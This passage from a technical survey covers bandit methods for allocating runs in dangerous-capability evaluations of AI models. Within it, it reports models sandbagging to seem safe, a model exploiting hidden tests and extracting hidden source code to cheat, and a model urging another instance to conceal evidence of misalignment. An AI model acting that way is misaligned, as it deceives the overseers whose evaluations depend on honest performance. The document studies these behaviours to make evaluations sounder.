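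Suppose the red team makes n attempts and the attackers make m, all drawn from the same pool of ideas. Before either side starts, the chance that the red team will find nothing and the attackers will succeed is at most m/(n + m), because any success is equally likely to fall anywhere among the n + m attempts. The red team can keep this chance at or below 5% by making at least 19 times as many attempts as the attackers. This calculation doesn't require knowing the success rates, but it fails if the attackers have better ideas.

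Barnett and Thiergart accept this approach to misuse in principle, but think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to bring out a model's full abilities. They suggest giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. That helps only if nobody steals the model, and they doubt that developers could stop a determined state from stealing it.

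The other danger is that the model performs worse in the test than it would in use. It might deliberately underperform to seem safe (*sandbagging*), avoid harmful tasks, or imitate a human's approach when it could do better. If a model always underperforms during tests, 300 failures put an upper bound only on its success rate in tests. Redwood calls the attempt to rule this out *generalization-bounding elicitation* and describes two methods.

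The first is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions without refusing. The developer has to list the ways the model might underperform, argue that the helpful-only training removes most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely. A general reluctance to do harm would probably show up during that training, where the developer could correct it, but sandbagging on only a few important tasks might not.

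The second method is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the dangerous task itself. This argument has three steps, and Redwood describes how each can fail.

1. *A model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks.* Suppose a developer splits ten dangerous tasks evenly into a training set and a test set. A model that sandbags only on a task about collusion would escape correction if that task were in the test set.
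2. *Training penalises underperformance.* Human graders may not recognise better work than their own, and human demonstrations may teach a worse strategy than the model would find for itself. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did.
3. *The penalty removes the underperformance.* There may be too few examples, or the sandbagging may be so rare that it hardly affects the training. A model might also avoid trying its best strategies, so that training never rewards them.

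Redwood judged that prompting a helpful-only model was enough because the models of the time couldn't yet sandbag selectively. Later models are far more capable, so a developer would have to make that case again for each one.

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models that they have trained to hide an ability. Hofstätter et al. (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, did this with several kinds of hidden ability. Prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. Redwood warns that a model which learned to sandbag by itself might do so differently from these artificial examples. Such tests also need a known level of performance for comparison, so they can't cover abilities that researchers have never observed.

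## Do dangerous-capability evaluations meet the methods' assumptions?

Most of the guarantees for extreme bandits assume that each configuration has a fixed score distribution, every run is an independent draw from it, every run uses the same amount of resources, and the scores are accurate. Published evaluations violate all of these assumptions, sometimes by enough to change which method an evaluator should use.

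### False successes

The longer a search for the best run lasts, the more likely it is that a scoring error decides the result. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 0.5% of failed runs. If an evaluator runs a configuration 300 times and it can't do the task at all, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

Errors can be much more common than this when models cheat. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans need to complete software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted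 hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

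METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Cheating changed the time horizon by a factor of more than 20, even though a time horizon summarises success rates over many tasks. The score of the best single run isn't averaged, so one run that cheats can determine it.

A bandit method can make undetected cheating a bigger problem. METR believes that scaffold prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so some configurations will cheat more than others. Suppose configuration A honestly solves a task in 2% of runs, while configuration B never solves it but cheats without detection in 10%. A method that favours high scores will give B most of the remaining runs. Checking only the winner at the end would reveal the mistake after those runs had been used.

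The evaluator should therefore read the transcript of each new record before choosing the next run. This takes little work if cheating is rare. When runs are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, the expected number of records in n runs is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about six for 300 runs.

Rerunning a successful configuration is a weaker check. A configuration with a 0.5% false-success rate has only a 10% chance of another false success in 20 more runs, so a second success is good evidence against a random grading error. But a configuration that really succeeds in 1% of runs has only an 18% chance of succeeding again in 20 runs, so failing to repeat a success doesn't show that it was false. Reruns also can't expose a systematic exploit, because a model that has found a way to read the hidden tests may well do it again.

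When review shows that the model cheated, counting the run as a failure treats the model as unable to solve the task honestly, which the run doesn't show. Excluding such runs can remove most of the evidence on the hardest tasks. When METR excluded them, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. In a search for the highest capability, it is better to fix the flaw that let the model cheat and run the task again.

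### Configurations that improve during the search

In practice, evaluators try to fix a configuration that performs poorly. AISI's elicitation checklist for its researchers includes finding and fixing serious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help. After ten runs and several repairs, a configuration's score distribution may be very different from what it was at the start.

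Bandit researchers study this situation as *rising bandits* or *improving bandits*. In the simplest version, configuration i scores fᵢ(t) on its t-th run, where fᵢ never falls as t grows. The score depends only on how many times the searcher has run that configuration.

*Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement is no larger than the one before. Without this assumption, one configuration could score 0 until it has received half the budget and 1 from then on, while all the others stay at 0. The budget would let a searcher test only one configuration for long enough to see whether its score rises.

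Even with diminishing returns, no method is guaranteed to come close to the oracle. Blum and Ravichandran prove that the *competitive ratio*, the oracle's best score divided by the method's expected best score, is at least of order √K in the worst case. They state the result for the total score and show in an appendix that it also holds for the best single score.

1. All K configurations improve at the same rate, scoring t/n on run t, until they have had n/√K runs.
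2. All but one then stop improving, at a score of 1/√K. The remaining one, chosen at random, continues to improve and would reach 1 if it got all n runs.
3. The searcher can't recognise the good configuration before that point, and the budget is enough to take at most √K configurations past it. The chance that the good one is among them is at most √K/K, or 1/√K.
4. Even if the searcher got the full score of 1 every time this happened, the expected best would be at most 1/√K + 1/√K = 2/√K. The oracle scores 1, so the ratio is at least √K/2.

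With 25 configurations and 100 runs, the configurations are identical for the first 20 runs. The table compares some simple strategies.

| Strategy | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.00 |
| Try configurations one at a time, dropping each at the first run without progress | 0.28 |
| Use one random configuration for all 100 runs | 0.23 |
| Equal split, four runs each | 0.04 |

The equal split has the best worst-case guarantee when score distributions are fixed. Here it comes last, because no configuration gets enough work to become good. An evaluator who expects to repair scaffolds during the search should therefore concentrate on a few at a time.

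Blum and Ravichandran's own method needs an estimate m of the score the best configuration would reach with the whole budget of n runs. It picks a configuration at random, keeps it as long as its score after t runs is above mt/n, and otherwise moves to another. With diminishing returns, the best configuration never falls below this line unless m is too high. For example, an evaluator who expects the best scaffold to reach 80 points after 40 rounds of work would drop any scaffold that scores less than 20 after 10 rounds.

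If m is right to within a constant factor, this method's ratio is of order √K, which matches the lower bound. If the searcher has to learn m, the ratio grows by a factor of order log K. However, the constants are too large for the guarantee to be useful. For example, with 25 configurations and both m and the budget unknown, the proven bound allows the oracle's best score to be hundreds of thousands of times higher than the method's.

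Faster early progress makes the problem easier. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, describes a condition under which a configuration reaches at least x^β of its final score after a fraction x of its runs. If β = 1/2, a configuration reaches at least half its final score in a quarter of its runs. For the total score, the ratio then grows like K^(1/3) instead of √K, apart from logarithms, where K is the number of configurations. With 25 configurations, that is about 2.9 instead of 5, ignoring constants.

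These results leave out the randomness of individual runs. In *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues, 2023), only the expected score rises, and the searcher has to name the best configuration when the budget runs out. The paper gives two methods that work if the budget is large enough, and shows that no method can succeed without a large enough budget.

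The assumption of diminishing returns is also doubtful for scaffolds. One new scaffold can bring a sudden jump in performance, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo, and a missing tool can keep a configuration's score at zero until someone adds the tool. The theory also leaves out repairs that carry over from one configuration to another. If the evaluator fixes a faulty command line that ten scaffolds share, all ten improve. Spreading runs across configurations would then be less of a disadvantage than the table suggests.

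### Searches that build on their own results

The configuration sometimes improves without human repairs. In evolutionary search with language models, a model proposes changes to a program, an automatic scorer evaluates them, and good versions become the starting point for later proposals, so successive calls within one search are not independent. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) reports running the same search ten times on each of three geometry problems. On two of the problems, several searches stalled at low scores while others continued to improve, although all had the same model, prompt and settings.

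Xing and colleagues therefore treat each search in progress as an arm. Their method, BaSE, starts ten identical searches and uses an ordinary bandit to decide which one gets the next call to the model. Averaged over eight combinations of model and problem, its average best score with 512 calls was 12.3% higher than that of the strongest of three existing evolutionary systems. On one problem, where a score of 1 is the best published result, BaSE with Thompson sampling averaged 0.87, while a single search that always built on its best answer reached 0.68.

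This is the closest practical test of a bandit on configurations that improve, and it measures success by the best score. But BaSE doesn't use an extreme bandit, and the 12.3% includes any benefit from starting ten searches instead of one. The problems were also mathematical, with an exact scorer. An evaluator could similarly run several copies of a promising agent and drop those that stall.

### Dependence, cost and comparability

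Separate runs can depend on each other even when no run builds on another, because they may share a network fault, a provider's change to the model, or a mistake in the instructions. If there is a 5% chance that a hidden fault makes every run fail, no number of additional runs can reduce the chance of missing a real ability below 5%. The money would be better spent on including a task that the model is known to solve, since a failure there would reveal the fault.

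Runs also differ in cost, which most extreme-bandit theory ignores. In AISI's test of Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run cost more than twice as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Suppose one configuration passes in 5% of runs and costs $85 a run, while another passes in 2% and costs $10. With $850, an evaluator can run the first configuration 10 times, for a 40% chance of at least one pass, or the second 85 times, for an 82% chance.

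Methods should therefore be compared at equal cost. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) plots its results against the budget spent. It points out that when configurations have different prices, even the initial random runs use different amounts of the budget from one search to the next.

Scores must also be comparable across configurations. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, using programs that repeatedly rewrite an agent's scaffold. Each search proposed 80 scaffolds and could test them on 300 questions. Testing every scaffold on all 300 is expensive, so they examined what happens when most are tested on only 60.

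Using the same 60 questions for every scaffold makes comparisons more accurate. If the scores of two scaffolds have variances σ₁² and σ₂² on a single question, and covariance σ₁₂ across questions, the variance of the difference between their averages on k shared questions is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)/k.

If the two scaffolds are tested on separately drawn questions, the covariance term is zero. Suppose both scaffolds pass half the questions and their results on shared questions have a correlation of 0.8. With 60 questions each, the typical error in the difference between their pass rates is 9 percentage points for separate questions and 4 for shared ones.

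Luo and colleagues replayed 24 complete searches to see how often limited testing would put two closely matched scaffolds in the right order. Testing each scaffold on a separate random set of questions ordered them correctly 63% of the time. This rose to 73% when both scaffolds were tested on the same questions, chosen to be informative, and a statistical model estimated their full scores. Without that model, the search made worse choices about which scaffolds to keep, because the first ten were scored on all 300 questions and the later ones on an unrepresentative 60.

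They also found that a rough score is enough to guide the search, but choosing the final scaffold can take more testing, especially when the search had little feedback. This is partly because the highest of many noisy averages is usually too high. If 20 scaffolds all have a true pass rate of 50%, and each is tested on a separate 60 questions, the best will appear to pass about 62%. Their method, EvalAlloc, reserves part of the testing budget for retesting the top-scoring scaffolds. It used about half as many tests as full evaluation, and the scaffolds it chose had a higher average score in most settings. They ran only three searches per setting, so the evidence is stronger for the reduction in testing than for the improvement in scores.

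EvalAlloc looks for the scaffold with the highest average over many questions, so an evaluator who wants one success on one hard task can't apply it directly. But the advice to use shared tasks still holds when the evaluator has to compare several configurations across a set of tasks.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging, unlike cheating, makes a model look weaker than it is. A search for the best run can still succeed if the model sandbags in only some runs. Suppose a configuration would pass in 5% of runs, but the model deliberately fails each run with 90% probability, independently of the others. The success rate falls to 0.5%, and the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one pass rises from 59 to about 600. The average success rate would be too low by a factor of ten, however many runs it included.

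The weakest assumption is that runs are independent. A model that recognises the test may deliberately underperform in every run, or only in runs where it has found a dangerous solution. More runs would then not help, and a bandit would give fewer runs to the configurations where the model is hiding the most capability.

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. It also describes incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR had access to the model's raw written reasoning, which can reveal an intention to fail. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported such openly bad behaviour, but says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This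 evidence doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol underperformed on purpose, but it does show why evaluators can't assume that a model was trying to succeed in the runs it failed.

### A few dozen runs

AISI's published results on its hardest cyber ranges are based on 10 to 12 runs of each model. An evaluator who ran each of ten configurations 20 times would have 200 runs in total. At that budget, QoMax-ETC's recommended settings require about 150 runs of each configuration, or 1,500 in all. Even with the very favourable constant from Achab and colleagues' simulation, ExtremeHunter would need about 22 forced runs of each, or 220 in all, which exceeds the budget. It would then estimate the tail from roughly the top 5% of each configuration's 20 scores, which is a single score.

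Small samples also make ordinary measurements imprecise. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Estimating the far tail of each configuration's scores is harder than estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

At these budgets an evaluator has to rely more on knowledge from outside the search, such as which scaffolds worked before. But AISI says current elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, so last year's best scaffold may be a poor choice for a new model.

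### What shape do the scores have?

The choice between methods depends on the tail of the score distribution, so the scores of individual runs from past evaluations would help an evaluator choose. AISI's figures for The Last Ones rule out some tail shapes. Scores can't exceed 32 steps, so the tail can't be heavy. Three of Claude Mythos Preview's ten runs in April reached that maximum, so the score behaves like a pass/fail test near the top, and none of the three limiting shapes applies.

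Baudry and colleagues assume that every configuration's scores are unbounded, so their guarantees for QoMax don't apply to a count of completed steps.

Speed-ups are a more likely source of heavy tails. Anthropic reports its models' speed-ups on AI research tasks where the model tries to make a program run faster. A speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one. If the chance of a new running time below t were proportional to t for small t, the chance of a speed-up above s would be proportional to 1/s, a heavy tail with α = 1. But hardware sets a minimum running time. If the original program takes 100 seconds and no version can take less than 0.5 seconds, the speed-up can't exceed 200. So the speed-ups could look heavy-tailed up to some maximum, with none above it.

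The headline speed-ups, a best case and an average, can't show which description of the tail is right. Even with ten top scores, an estimate of the tail's shape would typically be off by about 0.3, so a power law with α = 4 (a shape of 0.25) would be hard to distinguish from an exponential tail (a shape of 0). Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 100 top scores, or 2,000 runs if the top 5% are used.

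Xing and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from their geometry problems. They criticise most reports on evolutionary search for giving only the best of an unspecified number of runs, and they measured how the average best score V grows with the budget. With T rounds of N attempts each, they fitted

ln(1 − V) = β₀ + a ln T + b ln N + c ln T ln N.

With only one round, ln T = 0, and the gap below the best published result is proportional to N^b. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, b was −0.50, −0.29 and −0.17 on the three problems. Halving the gap would therefore take about 4, 11 and 62 times as many attempts. The Weibull class predicts this kind of power-law decrease for scores with a ceiling.

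The formula assumes a ceiling, so its fit to the data can't prove that one exists. It is also only approximate, since it implies a negative score for a single attempt on the third problem. Still, the available figures give no reason to assume a heavy tail, and scores on the cyber ranges clearly don't have one.

### Adaptive evaluation with other goals

Several research groups have used bandits to divide an evaluation budget, but with goals other than finding the best run. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) uses 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o customer-service agent on 70 airline scenarios, with 6 to 17 trials of each. Each scenario has a fixed impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an action that can't be undone, and the goal is to maximise the total impact score of all failures found.

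The method is a form of Thompson sampling. For each scenario, it draws a plausible failure rate from a Beta distribution and multiplies it by the impact score, then runs the scenario with the highest product. A regression on features such as whether a payment is involved supplies a first guess for scenarios it hasn't tried. The table shows the percentage of the best possible total that each strategy found.

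| Strategy | 50 trials | 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 24.9% | 37.0% |
| Usually pick the highest observed failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| Thompson sampling without scenario features | 81.8% | 90.3% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 90.1% |

A simple rule gets most of the benefit at 50 trials. The large gap between the equal split and the other methods also depends on counting repeated failures. Ten runs of one scenario that all produce the same serious failure earn 50 points here, but nine of them would not raise the maximum. The best possible total from 100 trials is 470, which requires at least 70 failures with an impact of 5. An equal split of 50 trials would include about four failures with that impact on average, so it would also almost always find the maximum.

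Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use a bandit to reduce uncertainty about how many prompts have a pass rate above a chosen level. Each arm is a prompt. If γ is the current probability that a prompt's pass rate is below that level, the uncertainty is the sum of γ(1 − γ) over all prompts. The method runs the prompt that should reduce this sum the most.

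Kher and colleagues' method needed 43% to 44% fewer outputs than an equal split on two sets of agent tasks, and fewer than half as many on a set of conversation prompts. It gave little advantage on JailbreakBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, because nearly all 100 prompts produced the same refusal behaviour.

This goal differs from looking for the most dangerous result. Suppose the level is 50%, all refusal rates are equally likely at the start, and the model refuses a harmful request ten times out of ten. The probability that its refusal rate is below 50% is then about 0.05%, so the method would move on to other prompts. But a request that produces a harmful answer 5% of the time has a 60% chance of ten refusals in a row, so an evaluator looking for one harmful answer would have good reason to keep testing the prompt.

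In *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider several objectives at once, such as accuracy and speed, when configurations differ in cost. They multiply a configuration's average scores on the objectives and look for the highest product per unit of cost. Their first method uses optimistic estimates of the scores and a low estimate of the cost. A second method tries to find every configuration that no other beats on all objectives, and its chance of error falls exponentially as the budget grows. They say their experiments with different models, prompts and sampling settings show the benefit of considering cost and several objectives together.

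The guarantee for the first method is very loose when costs vary widely. Suppose there are two objectives, the cheapest run costs a tenth as much as the most expensive, and the budget covers 100 of the most expensive runs. Even with the largest possible difference between two configurations, Xue and colleagues' bound allows over 100,000 runs of the worse one, although the budget could pay for at most 1,000. Dividing the expected benefit by the cost is still sensible, but an evaluator should replace the product of averages with the expected improvement on the current record.

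### Matching a method to an evaluation

Searches of the preprint literature found no dangerous-capability evaluation that used an extreme bandit, although developers may use one without publishing it. In the nearest test, Jones and colleagues chose between two query generators using a forecast from a separate first sample. Most of the recommendations below are therefore inferences from theory, simulations or other fields. All of the recommendations assume that someone reviews every new record, and that costs are similar or the evaluator adjusts for them.

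| Outcome | Budget | Suggested method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, no verified pass yet | Any | Spread runs over varied configurations, changing prompts more often than scaffolds | Proofs for configurations from one pool, and tests on mathematics and software bugs; inference for dangerous capabilities |
| Partial credit that predicts success | Tens of runs per configuration | Favour configurations that make progress, but keep some runs for the rest | Inference |
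| Ceiling that most runs come close to | 50 to 200 runs in total | MaxUCB | Tests in model tuning by Rezaei Balef and colleagues; inference for capability tests |
| Ceiling that few runs come close to | Tens of runs per configuration | Equal split | Inference; MaxUCB's guarantee is empty here |
| No ceiling, light tail | Tens of runs per configuration | Equal split | Inference from larger simulations, in which better allocation raised the best score only slightly |
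| No ceiling, heavy tail | Tens of runs per configuration | Equal split at first, then a moderate shift towards the highest scores | Inference |
| No ceiling, heavy tail | Thousands of runs | QoMax-SDA, or ExtremeHunter if the heavy tail appears in only a few runs and follows a power law | Simulations by Baudry and colleagues; inference for capability tests |
| Configurations that improve steadily with work | Enough to develop a few configurations | Work on a few at a time and drop those that fall behind a target | Proof by Blum and Ravichandran under diminishing returns; inference for scaffolds |
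| Task with a verified full success | Whatever remains | Measure the success rate or move to a harder task | Follows from the ceiling, since no run can score higher |
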